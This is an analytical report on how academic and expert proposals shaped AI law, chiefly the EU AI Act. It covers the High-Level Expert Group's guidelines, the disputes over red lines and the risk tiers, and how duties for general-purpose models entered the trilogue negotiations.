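# How Academic and Expert Proposals Become AI Law, and What This Means for Safety Research

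## What does it mean for an academic proposal to become AI law?

AI law is the body of binding rules on how people may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. An authority or a court can enforce these rules, unlike guidelines or companies' voluntary commitments. The largest single text is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but presidents have issued executive orders on AI, federal agencies have written rules under older statutes, and California and other states have passed their own laws.

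Researchers, expert groups and think tanks had already proposed some of the definitions, thresholds, duties and new public bodies in these texts before officials wrote them into law, often in altered form. A proposal's route is the channel by which it gets from its author to whoever drafts the rule, such as an expert group, a consultation, testimony or a researcher's move into government. Political scientists and sociologists were studying such routes decades before the first AI statutes, mostly in fields like health, welfare and the environment.

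### Who drafts, and when outsiders can supply text

In the EU, normally only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose a regulation. One of its departments, called directorates-general, writes a preliminary draft and sends it to the other departments concerned and to the Commission's Legal Service. Major proposals usually come with an impact assessment that compares the policy options. According to the Commission's online guide *Planning and proposing law*, an independent Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks each draft assessment, and the initiative in principle needs the board's positive opinion. Outsiders can contribute at this stage through a public portal called Have Your Say, and the Commission also invites particular groups to workshops, seminars and targeted consultations. The Commission can also appoint an expert group, as it did for AI in 2018.

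After the Commission publishes its proposal, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend it. The three institutions then settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. An outsider who wants to change the text at this stage has to persuade a member of Parliament or a national government to propose the change. Drafting continues after the law has passed, because the Commission can supplement or amend its non-essential parts through delegated acts. When preparing these acts, the Commission consults member states and, where needed, other stakeholders through expert groups.

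The drafting of a US executive order, a written directive from the president, is far more private. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction for Congress, traces the usual process to an order by President Kennedy. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, coordinates the draft and gathers comments. According to an account in the Yale Journal on Regulation, agencies send back legal and substantive edits, and the draft may circulate only once when time is short. No general rule requires the White House to publish a draft. An outsider's wording therefore gets in through someone who sees the draft, such as a presidential adviser or an agency lawyer, and it may leave no public trace. The next president can revoke the order with a signature.

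Agency rules leave a much better record. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, agency staff write a proposed rule, publish it and normally invite written comments, which go into a public file called a docket. The agency must answer significant comments when it issues the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it does not. A researcher can submit replacement wording, and anyone can compare it with the final rule.

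A state statute starts when a legislator agrees to carry a bill. Lawyers in the legislature's drafting office put it into legal form, committees hold hearings and amend it, both chambers vote (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes the bill. Outsiders can be involved from the start. In California, an organization that brings a legislator the idea for a bill, often with draft text, is called the bill's sponsor. Of the four procedures, this one gives a small group the most direct access to a first draft, though the group has no control over how committees then amend it.

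### What the law can take from a proposal

The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls the "use" of research elusive because its meaning shifts with the setting. Use is a little easier to identify in law, where one can at least inspect the text and ask what kind of thing entered it from the research.

The smallest thing a law can take from a proposal is a term or a definition. The AI Act's definition of an "AI system" closely follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. A threshold, usually a number, determines who a rule applies to. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A duty is a required action. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish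 a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. A law can also create an institution, such as the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Sometimes a law adopts only a way of seeing the problem, such as the idea that obligations should increase with the risk of a use.

A proposal can enter law in one of these forms without the others. Legislators may keep a researcher's term but drop the duty that gave it its point, or they may move an idea into a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its reasons but create no obligations. A researcher who finds a familiar phrase in a statute therefore learns little until they know what it requires anyone to do. Some forms are also easier to trace than others, because an unusual number has few possible sources, while a phrase like "risk-based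 regulation" has hundreds.

### Kingdon: proposals that wait for a window

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of timing in policymaking. It builds on an earlier "garbage can" model of organizations, in which people produce solutions for their own reasons, without a particular problem in mind. Kingdon describes three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems, which compete for officials' attention; policies, the proposals that specialists work on; and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three meet in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity.

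Academics belong mainly to the policy stream. In extracts reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon describes a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He calls this the "policy primeval soup". Ideas in it meet and recombine, but few survive. Those that do have usually gone through years of "softening up", in which their backers float a proposal, amend it after criticism and float it again. Policy entrepreneurs then get the proposal adopted. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's line that they "lie in wait" with a solution ready until they find a problem to attach it to.

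On this account, the timing of an AI law should depend on political events and public shocks, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while its content should come from proposals already in circulation. Research written in response to a shock should mostly arrive too late to shape the law. The adopted version should also combine several proposals, since policy ideas survive by being recombined.

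Kingdon's account is weak because it fits almost anything. After the fact, one can find a window behind every law that passed. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply the account superficially and never connect its metaphor to their results. Kingdon was also mainly explaining how ideas reach the agenda, and many get no further. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some of the policies on their agendas. AI examples include the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

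### Weiss: ideas that seep in

In an interview with Dale (2003), in *In Conversation*, the Harvard evaluation scholar Carol Weiss recalled delivering a three-volume evaluation of a program in the US "War on Poverty" of the 1960s and hearing nothing back. That disappointment led Weiss to spend much of her later work studying what officials do with research if they do not act on its findings.

The best evidence comes from interviews with 155 senior people in federal, state and local mental health agencies. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss reported that 11 percent said they never used social science research in reaching decisions on the job, and 22 percent said they did not do so consciously. Another 10 percent said they used it but could not describe how. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field, and only 7 percent could give a specific one. Direct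 transfer was rare, and examples were hard to elicit even when the interviewers pressed, but one federal official described research on follow-up care for alcoholics that had led to a requirement for hospital accreditation. These were American health administrators of the 1970s talking about social science, so the percentages should not be applied to the drafters of AI law, but those drafters very probably have the same difficulty saying where their ideas came from.

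Weiss called the indirect process "enlightenment". Conaway quotes the core claim from a 1977 article, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." Direct use depends on too many conditions being met at once. AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists them. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends partly on information. Clear findings must reach those people while they are considering the question, and the findings must not offend strong political interests.

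In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, Weiss named five channels through which ideas reach policymakers: their staff, blue-ribbon commissions, the mass media, interest groups, and loose "issue networks" of people with a long-term stake in a subject. Two of Weiss's observations bear on AI. Commissions appeal to politicians because the members have already fought out their differences, so a politician can endorse the report without fearing much opposition. And legislators often trust evidence more when it comes from an interest group than from an academic, because they know what the interest group wants.

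If Weiss is right, AI law should contain many concepts from research but few clauses traceable to a particular paper, and the concepts should take years to reach the law. Bad ideas should get through as well as good ones, because enlightenment doesn't filter them out, and Weiss warned that sensational findings can crowd out sound ones. In the 2003 interview, Weiss still said that research causing a specific piece of legislation was "not very common", but mentioned at least three environmental laws in Ukraine as exceptions. A safety researcher would like to know what makes such exceptions happen.

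### Haas: experts who agree

In Peter Haas's account, experts have real power under certain conditions. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy coordination, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in some domain. The members must also share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a policy project.

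Leaders who do not understand a technical problem cannot tell what their own interests are, and after a crisis their usual procedures may stop working, so they turn to specialists, who define the problem and propose remedies. If these specialists then take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, their influence outlasts the crisis. Haas expected them to have even more influence where officials are regulating an area for the first time and hold no strong views about it, as was largely the case with AI around 2020. The case studies in the same journal issue include the ozone layer, nuclear arms control and whaling.

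Haas acknowledged that politics tends to settle the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. One of the case studies, on postwar economic planning, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Haas's account implies that expert proposals should enter AI law where specialists agree and the public is not yet watching, and should have less influence as AI becomes a campaign issue. It also implies that similar rules should appear in countries where the same experts hold advisory posts.

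AI may not have an epistemic community. Researchers who fear that advanced systems will escape human control and researchers who study discrimination by present-day systems both have recognized expertise, but they do not share a causal account of what is going wrong. They may be better described as members of several competing communities. The theory also has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had developed little and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists in single cases, although Haas had asked for comparisons.

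The three accounts are mostly compatible, and a single law could support all of them. They differ on what happens when experts disagree. In Haas's account, disagreement leaves experts with almost no influence. Kingdon thought a policy entrepreneur with a finished proposal can succeed while colleagues are still arguing, and Weiss thought divided research gives every side ammunition.

### Grading a claim of influence

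Authors, funders and officials all have reasons to overstate or understate where a rule came from. It helps to sort their claims by the evidence behind them, strongest first:

1. The text of the law names the source. A recital of the AI Act recalls the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI.
2. An official drafter credits the source. State senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, said that the bill drew on an expert report that California's governor had commissioned.
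3. The texts match closely. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies report large training runs and computing clusters, as the president of the research organization RAND had urged in testimony to Congress that year.
4. Only timing or a participant's own word suggests influence. A think tank would be at this level if it told donors that it had inspired a bill, and could show only that its briefing paper came out three months earlier.

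A close match between a proposal and a law is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Several groups often propose the same thing at about the same time, so a clause may match five papers even if the drafter read only one of them, or none. The proposal and the law may also both draw on an earlier text. Sometimes the official influences the researcher, by describing a plan that the researcher then publishes a paper supporting. A match is stronger evidence when the shared detail is peculiar, such as an unusual number or an odd list of exceptions, and when the proposal demonstrably predates the first official draft.

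The grades measure the evidence for a proposal's influence, not how much the proposal mattered. Even the top grades do not prove causation. Some of the officials Weiss interviewed said frankly that they looked for studies to support positions they already held, and lawmakers may cite a respected name in a recital for the same reason. Conversely, officials who absorb an idea over years and forget its origin will not cite it, so real influence may show up only as grade 4, or not at all.

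Going further takes work that Haas called "straightforward but painstaking". Researchers have to establish who belonged to the group and what they believed, trace their dealings with officials, identify the credible alternatives that their influence shut out, and test other explanations. A robust study also compares places where the group was active with places where it was not, and policy before and after the group's involvement.

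A common rival explanation in AI is regulatory capture, in which firms control or distort the regulation meant to restrain them. AI companies employ many of the leading researchers, fund others and know more about their models than any regulator, so a proposal written by academics can still suit a company very well. Haas noted that many scholars think regulation in highly technical fields often results from collusion among interested parties. But neither a company's support for a rule nor its presence in an expert group shows capture. Showing capture requires evidence that the company moved the rule away from its public purpose. That evidence needs grading too, and a match between a company's comment and the final text is only grade 3.

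## What did the EU's expert group contribute to the first draft of the AI Act?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence supplied most of the headings under which the AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The case that it shaped the Act's bans and risk categories is weaker, and EU legislators did not adopt its definition of AI. The European Commission was resisting calls for new AI legislation when it set up the group in June 2018.

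Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group from inside the Commission. In *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter written with Karen Yeung, Smuha (2025) explains why the Commission was reluctant to regulate AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had just taken effect, and officials believed it would guard against the risks from AI and did not want to make it look outdated. Technology companies were publishing ethics codes and warning that regulation would put Europe even further behind the United States and China. The Commission therefore asked the experts for voluntary ethics guidelines and a separate report with policy recommendations.

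### Fifty-two members and nine months

The Commission chose the group's 52 members from 28 countries through an open call. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 including industry associations. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organizations in the group worked on consumer protection or civil rights. The chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organization BEUC, complained that industry dominated the group.

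Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, replied that no faction could impose its views, because the group adopted its documents by consensus and any member could write a dissent. Every member signed, and nobody dissented. This is a fair answer to the charge that industry could outvote everyone else, but a consensus rule also makes it easier for members to keep wording out, and most of the complaints about the Guidelines concern what the group removed.

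The expert group published its draft ethics guidelines on December 18, 2018, six months after its first meeting. The consultation closed on February 1, 2019, with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Many commenters objected that the draft blurred ethics and law. Some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to ward off binding rules. A small legal task force went through the text to separate ethics from law, and the group redefined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group also added a section on trade-offs between principles.

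Commenters also thought the draft's slogan of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow, and wanted the framework to cover all AI used in Europe. The Act does apply to foreign providers, but the GDPR already had a similar reach, so the idea probably didn't come from the consultation.

The High-Level Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements. The final version of April 8, 2019, had seven, mostly because the group merged related requirements, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance. The group also added societal and environmental wellbeing.

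### From guidelines to a legislative proposal

The group's Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019 attracted less attention than the Guidelines but went further. The group said public bodies should have to follow the Guidelines. It also asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president-elect, promised AI legislation. Smuha and Yeung write that "we will never know" whether the group prompted this promise. The only evidence that it did is the timing, which is grade 4.

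In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document outlining a possible law. Two members of the group, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, responded angrily in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the Commission had developed the White Paper without the group's direct input, and that the group's members had learned of it from the press. The proposal they liked best would require providers of high-risk systems to show that their systems met the rules before selling them. The group had asked for some oversight in advance, but the Commission took this mechanism from EU product-safety law, which already covers toys, lifts and medical devices.

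The group's Guidelines contributed to the draft's requirements for high-risk systems. The White Paper's list of possible duties for these systems covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, all of which have counterparts in the Guidelines. The Commission received 1,215 responses to the White Paper and published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, it reported that most respondents favored a risk-based approach. It also wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had piloted. Because the drafters themselves credit the Guidelines, the evidence for this link is grade 2.

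### The seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest duty in Articles 9 to 15 | What these articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system effectively | Personal autonomy as a general aim; an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9: risk management | Reproducibility of results |
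| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and governance of training, validation and test data | Privacy in general, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | Articles 11 and 12: technical documentation and automatic logs; Article 13: information for deployers | Explanations for the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: representative data and monitoring for bias | Participation by affected groups; universal design |
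| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | Article 9: risk management; Articles 11 and 12: records that an auditor can use | Redress for people harmed |

Societal and environmental wellbeing is thus the only requirement with no counterpart among the binding duties for high-risk systems. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists all seven requirements and describes this one as including the monitoring of long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy, but it recommends them only as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The recital also lowers their status by calling them "non-binding ethical principles", whereas the group had called them "requirements" and derived them from four more abstract ethical principles.

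Several of the other requirements changed meaning between the Guidelines and the draft Act, transparency most of all. Under the Guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive impact on their lives. Article 13 instead requires the provider to give instructions and information to the deployer, the company or public body that uses the system. Smuha and Yeung point out that the 2021 proposal gave no rights to the people on whom others use AI. The final Act added a right for some of them to demand an explanation from the deployer (Article 86). At Parliament's insistence, it also requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess effects on fundamental rights.

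The draft addresses fairness mainly through requirements for data. The expert group wanted developers to involve the people a system would affect. Article 10 instead requires suitable, representative datasets and checks for bias, so a provider could comply without speaking to any of those people.

Accountability now depends heavily on the provider's own judgment. Under Article 9, the provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung doubt that companies should make this decision when other people bear the risk. They also note that most of the high-risk requirements concern whether software works as described, which protects people's rights only indirectly. This is true, but the requirements probably had to be narrowed somewhat to be enforceable, because an authority would struggle to prove that a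 provider had neglected societal wellbeing, whereas it can check whether the provider kept logs.

The group wrote its requirements for all AI systems, but Articles 9 to 15 of the Act bind only high-risk ones. Even if a system's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider can exempt it by concluding that it poses no significant risk. The Council added that exemption during the negotiations, and Parliament kept it.

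### The dispute over red lines

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, the two men held several workshops, and their examples included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

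A leaked early draft of the Guidelines had a section on red lines, which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", as the law firm Freshfields reported in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The version published in December 2018 renamed the section "critical concerns" and included a note that members disagreed about how far these uses were a concern. The final Guidelines still discussed some of the examples but dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable".

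Metzinger blamed the industry members. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The successive drafts show that the wording softened, but the evidence about who softened it comes from two participants who lost the argument. Industry pressure is therefore plausible, but this evidence does not establish regulatory capture.

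Metzinger's complaint that no non-negotiable principles remained also goes a little too far. Smuha quotes a passage in the final text stating that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system should not go ahead in that form. Unlike a ban on a named practice, however, this passage leaves developers to decide which systems fail the test.

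In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Metzinger suspected companies of prolonging the ethical debate to delay regulation. The digital-rights organization Access Now, whose European policy manager sat on the expert group, supported the Guidelines' aims but insisted they could only be a first step.

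Smuha argued that critics who wanted law were wrong to blame the group, because the Commission had asked it for non-binding guidelines. She also argued that ethics and law complement each other, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the Commission had never ruled out new ones. The group's own Recommendations, she added, called for binding rules. Later events mostly support her, since the Commission proposed a law two years after the Guidelines. But the ethics work did cause some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing its deadline for the Guidelines.

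Two of Metzinger and Bergmann's four examples returned as bans in Article 5, both with conditions:

- **Citizen scoring.** The Act bans scoring people on their social behavior or personal characteristics, but only if it leads to unfavorable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the original data.
- **Facial recognition.** Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to search for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find people suspected of certain serious crimes. They also need prior authorization. Parliament tried to make the ban unconditional, but the exceptions came back in the trilogue.

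The Act addresses AI in disguise through a disclosure rule in Article 50, which requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act because it does not apply to military systems. Article 5 also bans practices that were not among the four examples, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet.

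If the group influenced these bans, it probably did so through the Recommendations, where it asked for a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks and raised possible rules on surveillance and citizen scoring. The Commission left the unacceptable category out of the White Paper, then made it the top tier of the 2021 proposal. The shared word "unacceptable" and the shared examples are grade 3 evidence of influence. However, campaigners were also demanding bans on facial recognition, and European politicians often cited China's social credit system as a warning, so the Commission could have found both ideas elsewhere.

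### What safety researchers tried

Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk had good access to the group. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, was one of its 52 members. CSER also announced that Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin had advised the group. The announcement does not link this advice to any passage in the Guidelines, so the evidence that the advice had any effect is grade 4 at best.

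The High-Level Expert Group's December 2018 draft contained a section on longer-term concerns. It named three possible developments: conscious AI, AI that acts on its own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The section argued that such events might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, which justified spending resources now on understanding them. An introductory note called the section highly controversial and asked the public for comments.

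Respondents were as divided as the members, so their comments did not settle the matter. Smuha recalls that the group argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of its last meeting. According to Klöver and Fanta, two prominent members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The group cut the section to a footnote, which said that some members saw such long-term risks and many others found them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had worked with Metzinger on text for the Guidelines toward the end of the process. He wrote on his blog that their text was left out of the final version.

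This defeat looks like what Haas would have predicted for a field whose experts disagree about what causes the problem. Industry lobbying explains it less well, since the reported threats came from academics and Smuha notes that on AGI the dividing lines often did not follow stakeholder groups. The consensus rule further weakened the safety researchers' position, because their opponents could prevail without winning the argument by refusing to sign. Duties aimed at large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models entered the Act only during the later negotiations.

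### Sources of the risk-based approach

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, a middle category with transparency duties, and low risk. At least three earlier texts or bodies of law could have inspired this classification.

The expert group's Recommendations of June 2019 called for "a risk-based approach to AI policy-making" and singled out unacceptable risks, but did not propose the draft Act's four risk categories. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts appointed by the federal government, came closer in October 2019. It proposed five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems, ranging from no special measures to a complete or partial ban. EU product-safety law, which is older than both proposals, already required stricter checks for more dangerous products.

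The Commission described the German model in the White Paper but proposed only two categories there, high-risk and everything else, which critics including Metzinger and Coeckelbergh criticized as too crude. The 2021 proposal is much closer to the German model. That is a grade 3 match, a little stronger than usual because the White Paper shows that the drafters had read the earlier text. The evidence for the expert group's influence is also grade 3, and rests mainly on the word "unacceptable". The general idea of regulating by risk came from neither the German model nor the expert group, since it was common in EU law long before anyone applied it to AI.

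Legislators also narrowed what counts as a risk. The group had asked them to consider "both individual and societal risks", but the Act's categories refer to health, safety and fundamental rights, which makes it harder to include harm to democracy or to society as a whole.

### Sources of the definition of an AI system

The expert group's December 2018 draft defined AI as systems designed by humans that pursue a complex goal by perceiving their environment, interpreting data, reasoning about it and deciding on the best action. In 2021, the Commission instead proposed a broad definition with an annex listing techniques, which it could amend as the technology changed. The Council wanted a narrower definition and Parliament a broader one.

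The definition in the final text instead follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's first definition, published in 2019, came from the work of its own expert group. The OECD revised the wording in November 2023, a month before the trilogue ended, and the Act repeats most of the revision word for word, including the unusual phrase "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers, from the input it receives". When the Council announced the deal that December, it said the definition followed the OECD's approach. The link is therefore grade 2, and the wording also matches very closely.

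The EU's experts may still have influenced the definition. Smuha reports that several of them also sat on the OECD's expert group, as did the Commission, so each group could have influenced the other. The OECD also adopted the EU group's term "trustworthy AI" for its principles of May 2019, five months after the group published it in its draft.

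## How did rules for general-purpose AI get into the AI Act?

The 2021 proposal imposed no duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Researchers pointed this out within four months. The Council first responded by exempting such systems, but it drafted duties for their developers before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament wrote stricter rules in 2023, and negotiators cut them back in the final deal that December after France, Germany and Italy objected.

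### A law organized by use

Under the 2021 proposal, an AI maker's duties depended on the system's "intended purpose". The maker of software for ranking job applicants would have had to manage risks and document the system, because hiring was on the list of high-risk uses, while the maker of a spam filter would have had almost no duties. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 deal.

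A large language model has no single intended purpose. If a start-up adapted one to rank applicants, the start-up would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to describe training data it had never seen and test another company's model for bias. The company that built the model had this information but no matching duty, because suppliers of pre-trained models were only asked, in a recital, to "cooperate, as appropriate". The Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models and expected providers to get what they needed from their suppliers. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared fitting general-purpose systems into this scheme to putting a square peg into a round hole.

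At least two groups raised the problem in August 2021, during the public consultation on the proposal. One was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) gave biased output from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example, according to *Literature note on Future of Life*.

The other group, researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, described the gap more precisely. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, imagined a company fine-tuning a general language model for use in law or healthcare. They wrote that the draft didn't make clear whether this company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements, which could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to deal with the problem "before these systems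 become more dominant in the market". But this was one point in a long list. They supplied replacement wording for the article on robustness, while on general-purpose systems they only asked the Commission to "consider" how to regulate high-risk uses.

### The Council's exemption, and then its duties

Member states take six-month turns holding the Council's presidency, which drafts the Council's compromise texts. Slovenia's draft, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), appeared on November 29. Under its new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would not, by itself, trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who put the system on the market for a high-risk use would become its provider and take on all the duties. This answered Clarke and colleagues' question in the developers' favor. The presidency said it had worked from the written comments of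 18 member states and from discussions within the Council.

The best-known insider account is Uuk (2026), *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and worked on these provisions. He calls the Slovenian text the "earliest hint" that the Act's structure had a gap, which is accurate, but he doesn't mention that the text was an exemption. Independent readers noticed the exemption at once, and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* reported that the draft excluded all general-purpose systems.

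France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. The Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated May 13, deleted Article 52a and gave general-purpose systems a title of their own. If people might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to:

- manage risks, govern training data and write technical documentation;
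- provide instructions for use and meet the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- check its own compliance and keep the documentation for ten years;
- help the companies that built high-risk products on the system to comply.

The drafters did this by reading "intended purpose" as "possible use" for these systems. They exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any developer that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. A developer with reason to expect misuse could not rely on the second exemption. Even so, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which grew out of a workshop of academics and campaigners, later called that exemption a "dangerous loophole".

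The French presidency described its recital on general-purpose AI as an updated version of Slovenia's. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published two months before the French text, had put general-purpose systems first. Its proposed definition also shares an unusual list of examples with the French one, running from image and speech recognition through "pattern detection" to translation. Since the French recital built on Slovenia's, the institute probably took the list from the Council rather than supplying it. The institute added that such systems can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". The French definition instead covered systems "intended by the provider" to perform general functions, which made the developer's intentions matter again.

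Companies fought the French text throughout 2022. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the lobbying through position papers and meeting records. Google told the Commission that it could accept requirements for documentation and transparency toward its customers, but objected to placing most of the burden on developers. The US government argued in an informal paper that developers had little control over how others used their systems.

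The Council, under the Czech presidency, responded by keeping the principle that high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems but postponing the decision on how. The Commission would specify that in an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation, 18 months after the law took effect. The draft also kept the exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. Wang dates the draft to November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on December 6.

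### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament was slower, so it wrote its rules after ChatGPT had become famous. In December 2022 its lead negotiators still left general-purpose AI out of the high-risk category and noted that they would deal with it separately. Two months later they proposed treating systems that generate text without human oversight as high-risk. By April 2023 they had settled on special duties for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

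Under the position Parliament adopted on June 14, 2023, developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any remaining risks. Developers of generative models would have had to disclose that AI had produced the output, design the model so that it did not generate illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. Because these duties would have applied however the model was eventually used, Parliament's position closed the gap in the 2021 proposal more completely than the Council's text did.

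Parliament's text also required providers of all AI systems and foundation models to follow the principles in the expert group's ethics guidelines. The final Act puts those principles in a recital, which is not legally binding.

Lobbying at this stage had little visible effect. Wang counted 67 registered meetings about the Act between lobbyists and members of Parliament in March 2023, the most in any month since the Commission published its proposal. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, but withdrew the remark two days later. Parliament nevertheless dropped the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses.

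Experts, meanwhile, were unusually united. In April 2023 researchers known for their work on discrimination and corporate power, including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak, published a brief with more than 50 signatories. The brief, the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must cover a broad range of such technologies. The Future of Life Institute worried much more about losing control of advanced AI, but it also wanted binding duties for developers. In 2019 a dispute among experts had reduced long-term risks to a footnote in the ethics guidelines. This time both camps wanted the same companies to be responsible, so they did not need to agree on which danger was greatest.

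### How the trilogue softened the rules

By the autumn of 2023 the largest American companies were mostly arguing about where strict rules should begin. Microsoft, for example, suggested using training computation to separate ordinary foundation models from advanced ones. On October 17 Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed extra duties for highly capable models, and a compromise seemed close.

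France, Germany and Italy then rejected binding rules for foundation models. According to Wang, their representatives announced this at a working-party meeting on November 9. Ten days later the three governments circulated an informal paper proposing codes of conduct instead. Agence Europe's *AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that they had still not accepted the Spanish approach when ambassadors prepared to meet on December 1. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after what *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls a 36-hour marathon.

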